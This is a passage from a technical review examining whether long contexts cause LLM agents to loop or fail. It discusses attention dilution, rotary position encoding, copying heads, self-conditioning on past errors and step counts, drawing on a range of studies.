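Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in short contexts and 40 of 100 in long ones. The accuracy would be the same whether the 40 extra failures were all loops or all confident wrong answers. If they came from the agent stopping too early, loops might even become rarer in long contexts, because an agent that has stopped can't repeat itself.

Loops also need errors that persist. If a long context raises the chance of a pointless repeat from 1% to 10% at every step, and the steps are independent, the chance that five given steps are all repeats is still only one in 100,000. Real steps aren't independent, because one repeat may make the next more likely. This dependence is then the main cause of the loop, and accuracy scores don't measure it.

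Testing the link between context length and loops or meltdowns requires studies that record how agents fail at each length. Few such studies exist, and their clearest results are about agents giving up.

### Studies that counted how runs failed

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted loops in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They split web tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then finding restaurants near the same airport. They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the parts to bring the history to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% with nothing inserted to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

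Across all context lengths, 44% of GPT-4.1's runs, 43% of o4-mini's, and 17% of Claude 3.7's were stuck in a loop when they reached the step limit. The agents often stayed stuck even though their instructions told them to recognize loops and try something else. But the breakdown of errors showed no clear trend with context length.

Loops may still have become more common as context grew. GPT-4.1's overall failure rate rose by about 42 percentage points, so at least one kind of failure must have become more frequent. If loops made up about half of its failures at every length, as they did overall, they would have risen from roughly 29% of runs to 50%. The results are consistent with an increase in loops, but they don't show that length turns other failures into loops.

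The inserted history also changed the task. The agent now started the second part on an unrelated website instead of where it had finished the first, and had to work out from its history where to return. In most of the runs where it never got back to the right site, it carried on with the last unrelated task, such as looking for restaurants on Yelp when it should have been looking for the map of an amusement park. Blank space of the same length could not have misled it like this. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) nevertheless cites Chung and colleagues for the claim that agents behave less and less coherently as their history accumulates, which goes beyond what Chung and colleagues measured.

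Some evidence suggests that coding agents repeat themselves more as context grows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of research on agent failures, describes a benchmark in which agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls as conversations grew longer. But failed calls were also accumulating, so it's unclear how much of the repetition was due to length.

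*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested whether a model can recognize what it has already seen, which an agent needs to do to avoid loops. Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records one after another and had to flag any record code that had appeared before. The context never exceeded 24,401 tokens. For codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half of the runs and 4 of 100 in the second half. So a growing context didn't make it worse at recognizing recent items, which are the ones that matter in a tight loop. But it missed 20 of 80 codes from 150 steps earlier, and this kind of error could lead an agent to redo old work.

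The most common late error was the reverse, reporting a new code as already seen. The model did this once in 3,860 cases during the first half and 39 times in 3,740 during the second. An agent with this fault would skip work it still had to do. Serval also checked for answers in a broken format, the nearest equivalent here to malformed tool calls. On one of the two computers in the experiment, broken formatting caused none of the unscorable answers on ordinary records.

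The model also had to number the records, and a small amount of extra text harmed its numbering far more than hundreds of steps did. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps without the extra text. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although the typical prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer (6,668 tokens compared with 5,861). A shorter insertion, which listed the codes seen so far, also caused numbering errors in every run. These increases in total length are too small to explain the errors.

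The most detailed evidence is on early stopping. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four large open models difficult research questions and recorded how each run ended. Short failed runs mostly ended in confident wrong answers. As runs got longer, the agents increasingly gave up or offered an answer they described as uncertain. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, GLM-4.7 gave up in 38.6% of runs and gave an uncertain wrong answer in another 19.6%. Its runs averaged 67,100 tokens, only about a third of its roughly 200,000-token window.

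Hard questions take more searching, so the long runs probably included more questions that the models couldn't answer at any length. Xia and colleagues checked this by asking each question five times. Even on questions that a model usually got right, it often gave up or answered uncertainly in the attempts that failed. The model could have found the answer in those attempts, but this result doesn't show that length made it stop.

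They also had another model label the steps in which the agent was struggling, meaning that it had repeatedly failed or was making no progress. For GLM-4.7, among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of such steps more often ended in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer. Longer runs also ended this way more often than shorter runs with a similar share. However, a longer run with the same share usually has more failures in total, so the apparent effect of length could be an effect of the number of failures. For example, if half of the steps are struggles, a run of 10 steps has 5 of them and a run of 40 has 20.

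An experiment in an earlier version of the paper supports the same conclusion. Xia and colleagues deleted the agent's older reasoning from its history, including its remarks about what it had failed to find, but kept the search results. GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs then grew to 73,200 tokens on average, because the agent searched more to make up for what it had lost. Yet across the tests, deleting the reasoning made agents give up less often and give fewer uncertain wrong answers.

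An agent that stops and reports that it can't find an answer has abandoned the task but is still coherent. In most of the failures that Xia and colleagues counted, the agent either did this or gave a guess that it admitted was uncertain, and neither is a meltdown.

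## Why long inputs are harder for transformers

A long input can hurt a transformer's performance in two ways. More tokens compete for the same attention, which is called attention dilution, and some tokens sit at distances that were rare or absent in training. How well a model handles those distances is called its length generalization. The two problems have different remedies, and either can occur alone. A model trained on million-token texts still has to divide its attention among a million tokens. Conversely, when Du and colleagues blocked all attention to filler tokens, accuracy still fell, even though the filler could not dilute attention.

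Both mechanisms can explain wrong answers. It is much less clear that either can explain loops.

### The lead a relevant token needs

Each of the parallel attention operations in a layer is called an attention head. For the current token, the head computes a vector called a query, and for every token in the context it computes a vector called a key. A token's score e is the dot product of its key with the query, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax turns the scores of all n tokens into weights:

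wᵢ = exp(eᵢ/θ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ/θ)

The temperature θ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest score. It is normally fixed, and we can set it to 1. Suppose one token is relevant and its score exceeds the others by d, while the other n − 1 scores are all equal. Its weight is then

w = eᵈ / (eᵈ + n − 1)

If the relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than each of the others, it gets as much weight as about 22,000 (e¹⁰) of them combined. It therefore receives most of the attention in a short context, but only a small share when the context is much longer than 22,000 tokens.

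| Tokens in context | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The last column is d = ln(n − 1), which grows slowly. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by only 2.3 points, so a model that has learned to produce somewhat larger scores can cancel the effect. Real texts are harder than this example because the other scores vary, and a longer text is more likely to contain an irrelevant token that scores high by chance.

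### What the dispersion theorem covers

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest possible scores differ by at most δ, every attention weight lies between e^(−δ/θ)/n and e^(δ/θ)/n, where n is the number of tokens and θ is the softmax temperature. As n grows, all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, including that of the most relevant token, even if its score stays ahead of the others by a fixed amount.

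Their theorem extends this to whole transformers by showing that the scores must be bounded. It assumes a finite vocabulary, layers that are continuous functions, and softmax attention over all the tokens with a temperature above zero. The finite vocabulary bounds the vectors entering the model. Continuous layers keep them bounded, and attention only takes averages, so the scores have limits that don't depend on the length of the text. The largest weight on any token in such a head therefore approaches zero as the text gets longer.

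But that length can be extremely large. The upper limit e^δ/n only restricts attention once n exceeds e^δ. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap δ in Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the average over all heads was 5.7. If the gap stayed that size at 100,000 tokens, no token could receive more than 0.3% of an average head's attention. The largest gap in the 7-billion-parameter model was 32.7, and the limit for a head with that gap has no effect below about 100 trillion tokens. A model may need only a few sharp heads, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the heads that matter lose their focus at the lengths agents reach.

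The paper also describes a small experiment in which a model with a single attention head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention weights were too spread out raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. A lower temperature gives more weight to whichever item already scores highest, so it doesn't help when the wrong item scores highest. The modest gains suggest that the wrong item often did.

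### Dilution in a retrieval model

The most direct evidence that dilution harms a trained language model comes from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a small Qwen3 model to search a collection of documents placed entirely in its context. Each document carried a random four-digit code, and the model had to output the code of the document that answered a question at the end of the input. The model was trained on 256 documents at a time and tested on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

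The position numbers restarted from zero in each document, and the question always began at position 300. Adding more documents therefore never exposed the model to unfamiliar distances. This is the reverse of the experiment by Du and colleagues.

The table gives results on questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. For comparison, it includes a conventional retriever built from the same base model. The retriever turns each document into a vector separately and picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's, so it never divides attention among documents. The last column is the right document's share of the output of layer 19, where the model's answer starts to become fixed.

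| Documents | Model correct | Conventional retriever correct | Right document's share of layer 19 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.01 |

The retriever's decline shows that a bigger collection is harder to search even without dilution, because it contains more documents that resemble the right one. Dilution could explain only the gap between the two middle columns, which opens somewhere after 1,000 documents. The total strength of the layer's output fell by only 36%, so the later layers still received a fairly strong signal, but almost all of it now came from irrelevant documents.

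At 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still gave the right document the top score for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. For the questions in that gap, the information was lost after a head had ranked the right document first, as expected from dilution. At 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8% of the questions. Dilution can't explain why a wrong document came first, because the softmax never changes the order of the scores. Much of the failure at that size must be confusion between documents.

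Gollapudi and colleagues then reduced the dilution. When they let the later layers attend only to the 256 documents that an earlier layer had scored highest, accuracy at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to the conventional retriever's. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents instead raised accuracy to about 17%. Such large gains from changing the attention calculation are good evidence that dilution caused most of the gap.

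Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test. The drop looks like dilution, but nobody outside Google can inspect the model's attention weights, and the conventional retriever fell nearly as far. The test also can't reveal loops, because every answer is a four-digit code.

### Remedies that change the formula

The multiplication that Gollapudi and colleagues used is called scalable softmax. It replaces each score eᵢ with s·ln(n)·eᵢ, where s is a constant learned in training. The weight of the relevant token becomes approximately

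w ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sd))

If sd is greater than 1, this weight rises with length. With s = 0.43, its value at the start of training, a token with a lead of 3 has a weight of 0.88 among 1,000 tokens and 0.98 among a million. For a token with a lead of 2, sd is only 0.86, so the weight drops from 0.28 to 0.13 over the same range. The remedy therefore prevents dilution only for tokens with a large enough lead, and slows it for the rest.

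Entmax changes the function itself, so that weights can be exactly zero:

wᵢ = [(α − 1)eᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

The plus sign means that negative values become zero, and τ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to one. α must be greater than 1, and higher values produce more zeros. Tokens below the threshold get zero weight, so adding a million more of them doesn't change the weights of the others. With α = 2, a token that scores 1 higher than all the others gets all the attention at any length. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) combined entmax with length-dependent scaling. They trained a small model on sequences of 64 tokens to recall which items went together, and it was still 95.3% accurate at 65,000 tokens. The model also used a different way of encoding positions, which contributed to the result. The weakness of entmax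 is that a relevant token gets no attention if it falls below the threshold.

Sparse attention keeps the softmax but computes it over fewer tokens, as when the later layers were restricted to 256 documents, so the n in the denominator becomes the number of tokens selected. Most methods of this kind select a fixed number of blocks of text, regardless of how many the current step needs. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) instead uses entmax to set the number of blocks, and it matched the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75% of the context. If the selection misses the relevant block, the later calculation can't recover it.

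*Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding et al., 2026) drops the rule that attention weights must add up to one. A token gets weight only for the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises roughly with √(ln n), because the highest accidental score among n irrelevant tokens tends to rise at that rate. A head can therefore give every token zero weight when none is relevant.

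An agent's user can't apply any of these to a commercial model, though the model's provider may already have. The dispersion theorem doesn't cover attention that uses entmax or a hard selection of blocks, so it may not apply to every commercial model.

### Rotary positions

A score based only on the content of two tokens doesn't depend on how far apart they are, so most language models add this information through rotary position encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed speed. When the head compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters. The score therefore depends on the distance m between the tokens:

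score(m) = Σₖ aₖ cos(m·ωₖ + φₖ)

The content of the tokens determines the strengths a and starting angles φ. Each pair's speed ω is the same for all tokens, and the speeds range from very fast to very slow. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with settings like those of Meta's Llama 3. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn.

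Training on texts of 32,768 tokens covers every angle of the fast pair but only a small part of the slow pair's circle, so a longer text produces slow-pair angles that never occurred in training. Long distances are also rare within the trained length. A text of 32,768 tokens contains 32,767 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair at the maximum distance, and most training texts are shorter than that.

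Developers extend the range by keeping the angles within familiar limits. Position interpolation divides all position numbers by a constant, so that a text of 32,000 tokens fits into the range from 0 to 8,000. This makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN mainly slows the pairs that already rotate slowly, and it also adjusts the softmax temperature. *Jet-Long* (2026), which proposes another such method, likewise treats unfamiliar positions and spreading attention as separate failures. It presents rescaled positions as the remedy for the first, and temperature or penalties as the remedy for the second.

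Stretching can greatly improve a model's scores on inputs longer than its training texts. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, trained a model with about a billion parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens and tested it on RULER. It scored 39.7 at 4,000 tokens and 0.01 at 8,000. With YaRN and no further training, it scored 35.6 at 8,000 tokens and 30.3 at 16,000.

### Abrupt collapse past a limit

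Older models can fail suddenly when the input is longer than the texts they were trained on. *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the perplexity of Llama 2, which was trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On scientific papers, it was 3.8 at 4,000 tokens and about 8,500 at 8,000. At 16,000, the calculation returned no valid number.

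Han and colleagues found that raw attention scores jumped to much larger values once the text passed the trained length, while the spread of attention increased with the logarithm of the length, without a jump. They then let each token attend only to the start of the text and the most recent stretch, and capped distances between tokens at the longest one in training. Perplexity at 8,000 tokens returned to 3.3, though the model could no longer attend to the middle of the text.

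The start of the text matters because attention weights must add up to one. Even when no token is relevant, a head must put its attention somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first few tokens, which contribute almost nothing. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a book, keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens to save memory, and perplexity reached 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

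This collapse happened with only 1,024 tokens in context, a quarter of the length that Llama 2 trained on, so a long context was not the cause. The effect was smaller in another model, Falcon-7B. In a similar test with 2,048 tokens, losing the first four tokens raised its perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

Wertheimer and colleagues link attention sinks to rotary encoding. In Llama 3, the share of attention on the first token was stable up to the trained length of 8,000 tokens, then fell toward zero. Past that length, the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions had turned far enough for unrelated keys and queries to line up by accident, and heads that should have stayed idle passed on information from the wrong tokens. Unfamiliar distances between tokens can therefore spread attention too widely, even though the number of tokens is not the root cause.

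These perplexity figures don't show what the model writes past the limit. A perplexity of 8,500 could come from a model that gives every next word about the same probability or from one that gives nearly all the probability to repeating the last word, since both predict a real book badly.

### What an agent on a commercial service can meet

A provider presumably sets the context window within the range that it has trained or extended the model to handle. Recent models score lower on GraphWalks at a million tokens than at 256,000, but the drop is far smaller than a fall from 39.7 to 0.01. An agent that uses such a service should therefore decline gradually inside the window rather than collapse past a hard limit. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can cause a collapse by setting the context length too high.

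An agent is also unlikely to lose its attention sinks when the harness deletes old messages. The harness sends the shortened history as a new prompt, whose first tokens can serve as sinks, and the service reprocesses the part that changed. Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of recomputation and found that it performs well but is slow. The sinks would be lost if the serving software discarded the first tokens from the model's stored calculations and carried on, but engineers have known since 2023 to keep them.

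Position can gradually degrade a transformer's performance even inside the context window. Wu and colleagues show that rotary encoding involves a trade-off between pairs of dimensions that rotate quickly and pairs that rotate slowly. The fast pairs let a head distinguish neighboring tokens, but over long distances they act like noise that can reverse which of two tokens the head prefers. The slow pairs are steadier but hardly change from one token to the next. Under certain conditions, a given comparison between two tokens has a length beyond which no balance of fast and slow pairs avoids both problems. This result concerns a single head in a single layer, and a model's many heads can compensate for one another. But changing the strength or rotation of the fast pairs, without training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B, so the trade-off does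 affect whole models.

This makes gradual decline the relevant kind for agents. Unlike a perplexity of 8,500, it can't account for incoherent text without a further mechanism.

### Repetition measured against length

The third premise of the length explanation is that loops are part of the drop in performance. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this directly in *Copy Less, Ground More*. They gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems surrounded by irrelevant numerical descriptions, in prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and calculated how much of each model's written reasoning consisted of three-token sequences that also occurred in the prompt.

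All seven models copied more as the prompt grew. The rate rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least, and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Longer prompts make accidental matches of short sequences more likely, so Fang and colleagues also counted ten-token sequences. With a 64,000-token prompt, more than half of the ten-token sequences in the output of Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, came straight from the prompt.

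Heavy copying was associated with failure. For DeepSeek V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 55% to 64% when fewer than 40% of the ten-token sequences were copies. As copying rose above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from around 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps. Correct answers also copied more of the relevant text and less of the irrelevant text than wrong answers did.

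A model that fills 58,000 tokens with passages from its prompt is close to degenerate output. But Fang and colleagues measured copying from the input rather than repetition, and a model can copy a hundred different sentences without repeating any of them. A longer prompt also gives a model that checks its prompt carefully more statements to quote and rule out.

*One Byte, One Token* (2026), which describes converting a Qwen model to read text byte by byte, reports actual repetition. Before the conversion, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a Chinese task that followed 24,000 to 32,000 tokens of other text. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and there is no short-context rate to compare it with. After the conversion, training on 200 clean long texts lowered the rate from 20% to zero. The drop would make sense if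 the model had lacked practice at such lengths, but even if the true rate had stayed at 20%, ten attempts would show no repetition about one time in nine.

General research on repetition gives length no special role. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) groups explanations into those that attribute repetition to repetitive training text and those that attribute it to the trained network, particularly the parts that copy. Both kinds of explanation would apply to short texts as well as long ones.

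### From dilution to copying

Dilution might still lead to loops through the parts of a transformer that copy earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that complete patterns. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head predicts B. One layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. A later layer attends to a token whose record matches the current token, and copies it. This copying is very useful for following a format or reusing a name.

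Repetition can reinforce itself. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that, in the models it examined, attention to an earlier token more than doubled when the two tokens before it matched the current text instead of just one. A third matching token raised attention further. Each word of a repeated sentence therefore lengthens the match and strengthens the model's attention to the next word in the earlier copy.

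*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) shows the self-reinforcement directly in models that listen and talk at the same time. In long conversations, these models tend to get stuck on a word such as "yeah". The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the models' recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. The insertions barely changed the length of the conversation, so their content must have produced the effect. In ordinary conversations, the word a model later got stuck on was already becoming more common before the loop began.

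The conjecture is that long contexts cause loops because the tokens that indicate what to do next, such as the instructions and the latest result, receive less attention. The copying heads would then have more influence on the next token. An agent's context consists largely of its own earlier actions, so copying from it would mean repeating an action.

Dilution within one head can't produce this shift. The ratio between two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding neutral tokens shrinks the weights on the task evidence and the copied pattern by the same factor. The balance can change if different heads attend to them. Suppose the relevant instruction has a lead of 8 in one head, and an exact match in the history has a lead of 12 in another.

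| Tokens in context | Weight of the instruction | Weight of the exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The copying head would then keep working long after the other head had lost its target. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such leads in an agent. But it fits with one result: *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* found that attention reaching far back in a text favors exact word matches.

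The balance can also change because the history fills up with similar actions. After twenty near-identical commands, the model has twenty places to copy from, while the instruction still appears only once. If this is the cause, repetition would increase as the context grew, but adding neutral text would not increase it.

Positions that a model rarely or never saw in training could also lead to loops. According to *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), a model copying a long text relies partly on position and partly on matching the surrounding words. Past the trained length, the use of position breaks down. Matching becomes unreliable when similar passages occur more than once. With both problems, a model could jump back to an earlier copy of a passage and go through everything after it again, which would be a loop. The paper reports both problems, but the jump back is an inference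 from them.

The Pokémon example doesn't show which of these explanations is right. *Gemini 2.5* explains that the harness stored the agent's sequence of actions in the context, along with the summaries, so the context was full of button presses that were easy to copy. The route-finding tool handled long contexts well, but it didn't have to continue a list of its own moves.

Faint evidence doesn't always lead to copying. In the example from Du and colleagues, the model called a solvable problem unsolvable, and the search agents studied by Xia and colleagues mostly gave up or guessed. An agent can also repeat an action without copying, because it no longer attends to the record of having taken it. Dilution would contribute to this too, and the repetition would look the same as copying in a transcript.

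## Errors and steps as rival causes

Mistakes and steps accumulate during a run along with tokens, and either could cause the failures that people attribute to context length. A model may make more mistakes after reading its own earlier ones, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. It is also possible that the history is harmless and that long tasks fail more often only because there are more steps at which the model can go wrong. If each step depends on the one before, a single failure can ruin the rest.

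Editing the history can help distinguish these explanations. If errors cause the failures, replacing wrong answers with right ones of the same length should reduce them. If only the number of steps matters, editing the history should make little difference.

### A running sum with rewritten answers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested self-conditioning on a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. It then gets one word per turn, adds that word's number to a running total, and replies with only the total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right replies are 88, 57 and −7.

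The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous reply. If the model replies 61 instead of 57 and then has to subtract 64, the 61 is scored as wrong but a next reply of −3 is scored as right, because 61 − 64 = −3. An early mistake therefore doesn't make later turns wrong, so a falling score means the model is making new mistakes.

Five of the seven Qwen and Gemma models in the main test did the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate can't fully explain these failures.

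To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A wrong number takes up about as much space as a right one, so they could vary the share of errors while keeping the context length and the number of turns the same.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier reply was correct. Sinha and colleagues attribute this drop to context length, but a turn adds only a word and a short number, perhaps 25 tokens with the chat format's markers, so 100 turns would add about 2,500 tokens. The drop could have come from the long run of nearly identical exchanges rather than the amount of text. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, which is good evidence for self-conditioning because neither length nor the number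 of steps can explain this further drop.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in the prompt. A model trained to predict likely text will continue a series of correct answers with a correct one and a series full of mistakes with another mistake. The Gemma models also imitated their history by dropping step-by-step reasoning when their earlier replies contained none, even though the instructions asked for it.

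### Larger models and reasoning models

In larger models, 100 turns of correct history did almost no harm, but errors still did. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors rose. This doesn't show that length can't harm large models, since the whole conversation was probably shorter than a single long tool result in a coding agent's history.

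Models that reason before answering did not self-condition. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may have let them approach each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers inspected never referred back to earlier answers. An agent can't ignore its history like this, because it has to know which files it has edited and which fixes it has tried.

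Less thorough remedies were not as effective. Merely prompting the Gemma models to reason step by step did not protect them. Asking the models to check their previous total helped Gemma at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in real agents by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). One annotation describes an "endless loop of query reformulation". But they searched for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes, and a loop caused by a long context would also fit that description.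 The percentages show that repeated mistakes are common in failed runs, but not what causes them.

### Failed actions in an agent's history

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with ALFWorld agents in *The Cost of Failure*. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Difficult tasks could cause both the errors and the low success rate, so the researchers also changed the history directly.

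They paused runs a quarter of the way through or halfway and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The failed actions left the simulated house unchanged and didn't use up any of the agent's remaining actions. For comparison, they inserted an equal number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history.

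| Turns inserted | Failures, a quarter through | Neutral, a quarter through | Failures, halfway | Neutral, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The failures did more harm than neutral text in every comparison, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. But with three turns inserted, the neutral text accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. The harm from neutral turns grew with their number, while the extra harm from failures didn't clearly do so. If that extra harm really levels off this early, the content of 40 failures may not be much more harmful than that of 4, though differences this small could easily be noise.

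The results in the neutral column also give little support to attention dilution. Three turns of a text game probably come to a few hundred tokens at most, which would barely change how much attention the rest of the context receives. A more likely cause is that the inserted turns interrupted what the agent was doing.

Deleting the most recent failure from existing histories raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The two results come from different sets of runs. Deletion also shortens the history, but inserting two neutral turns lowered success by at most 3.8 points, so the shorter text alone is unlikely to explain the large gain from deleting two failures.

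Wang and colleagues scored success and did not count loops, but they describe a run that turned into a loop. The agent picked up a bowl at a desk, tried an unavailable action, and kept trying invalid actions after the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies this behavior and reports that agents built on small models repeat a call just after being told it failed. In the paper's account, a failed call should make the model less likely to produce the same call next, but putting the call in the history also gives the model something to copy. The paper's remedy is to prevent the model from generating the exact call that failed.

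A real history may also contain recoveries, unlike the histories that Sinha and colleagues rewrote. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. The agent recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. In 79.4% of the recoveries from a second error of the same type, the agent took no more steps than it had the first time. Some types of error may simply be easy to fix, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. But if a recovery serves as a useful example, a failure count that includes solved problems will overstate the danger.

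### An error that persists without causing new ones

Self-conditioning means that old errors lead to new ones. A single error can also persist, which may look the same in the results. Serval demonstrated this persistence in an experiment where Qwen3-8B had to number a long series of records. At about record 100, the researcher changed the number in the model's own reply so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the last correct number came before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

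Sinha and colleagues would score every reply after the change as correct because the model keeps adding one to its previous number, although none of the replies matches the true count. A study that compares each step with the true state could therefore report worsening performance when the model has made only one mistake.

Serval then tried to repair the numbering while irrelevant text kept disrupting it. With irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 records. When a short reminder of the correct number was added, the count never went wrong. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help, and the count went wrong in 19 runs. The reminder lengthened the typical prompt at step 100 only slightly, from about 6,656 tokens to 6,672. In this range, the content of the added text mattered much more than its length. In real use, however, an agent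 would need another program to supply the correct number.

One reminder was often not enough to stop the counting errors. Fifteen runs received a single reminder just after their first error. Eight of them then counted correctly for at least five steps, but four of those eight later miscounted again.

The same study also contains evidence that errors are not the only cause of decline. Serval counted failures to tell old records from new ones, but only up to the first mistake of any kind, so the history before each counted step was free of errors. On one computer, the model made 3 mistakes in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it, a rise from about 0.1% to 1.3% per step. The second computer gave almost the same result. Earlier mistakes can't explain this rise, but the growing number of similar record codes could, rather than the length of the text. With so few mistakes, the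 evidence is only suggestive.

### Mittal's case for the number of steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps, not context length, drives the decline. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs. In three kinds of task, the model receives a series of operations and must keep account balances up to date, follow one variable through many assignments, or edit a short text repeatedly. In a fourth, closer to what agents do, the model follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool that reveals the next link.

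For the first three tasks, Mittal compared three ways of delivering the same operations:

- In the natural version, the model gets one operation per turn and sees the whole history.
- In the compressed version, it also gets one operation per turn, but sees only recent turns and a state carried forward from earlier ones.
- In the padded version, it gets all the operations in one turn. Despite the name, this version contains no filler.

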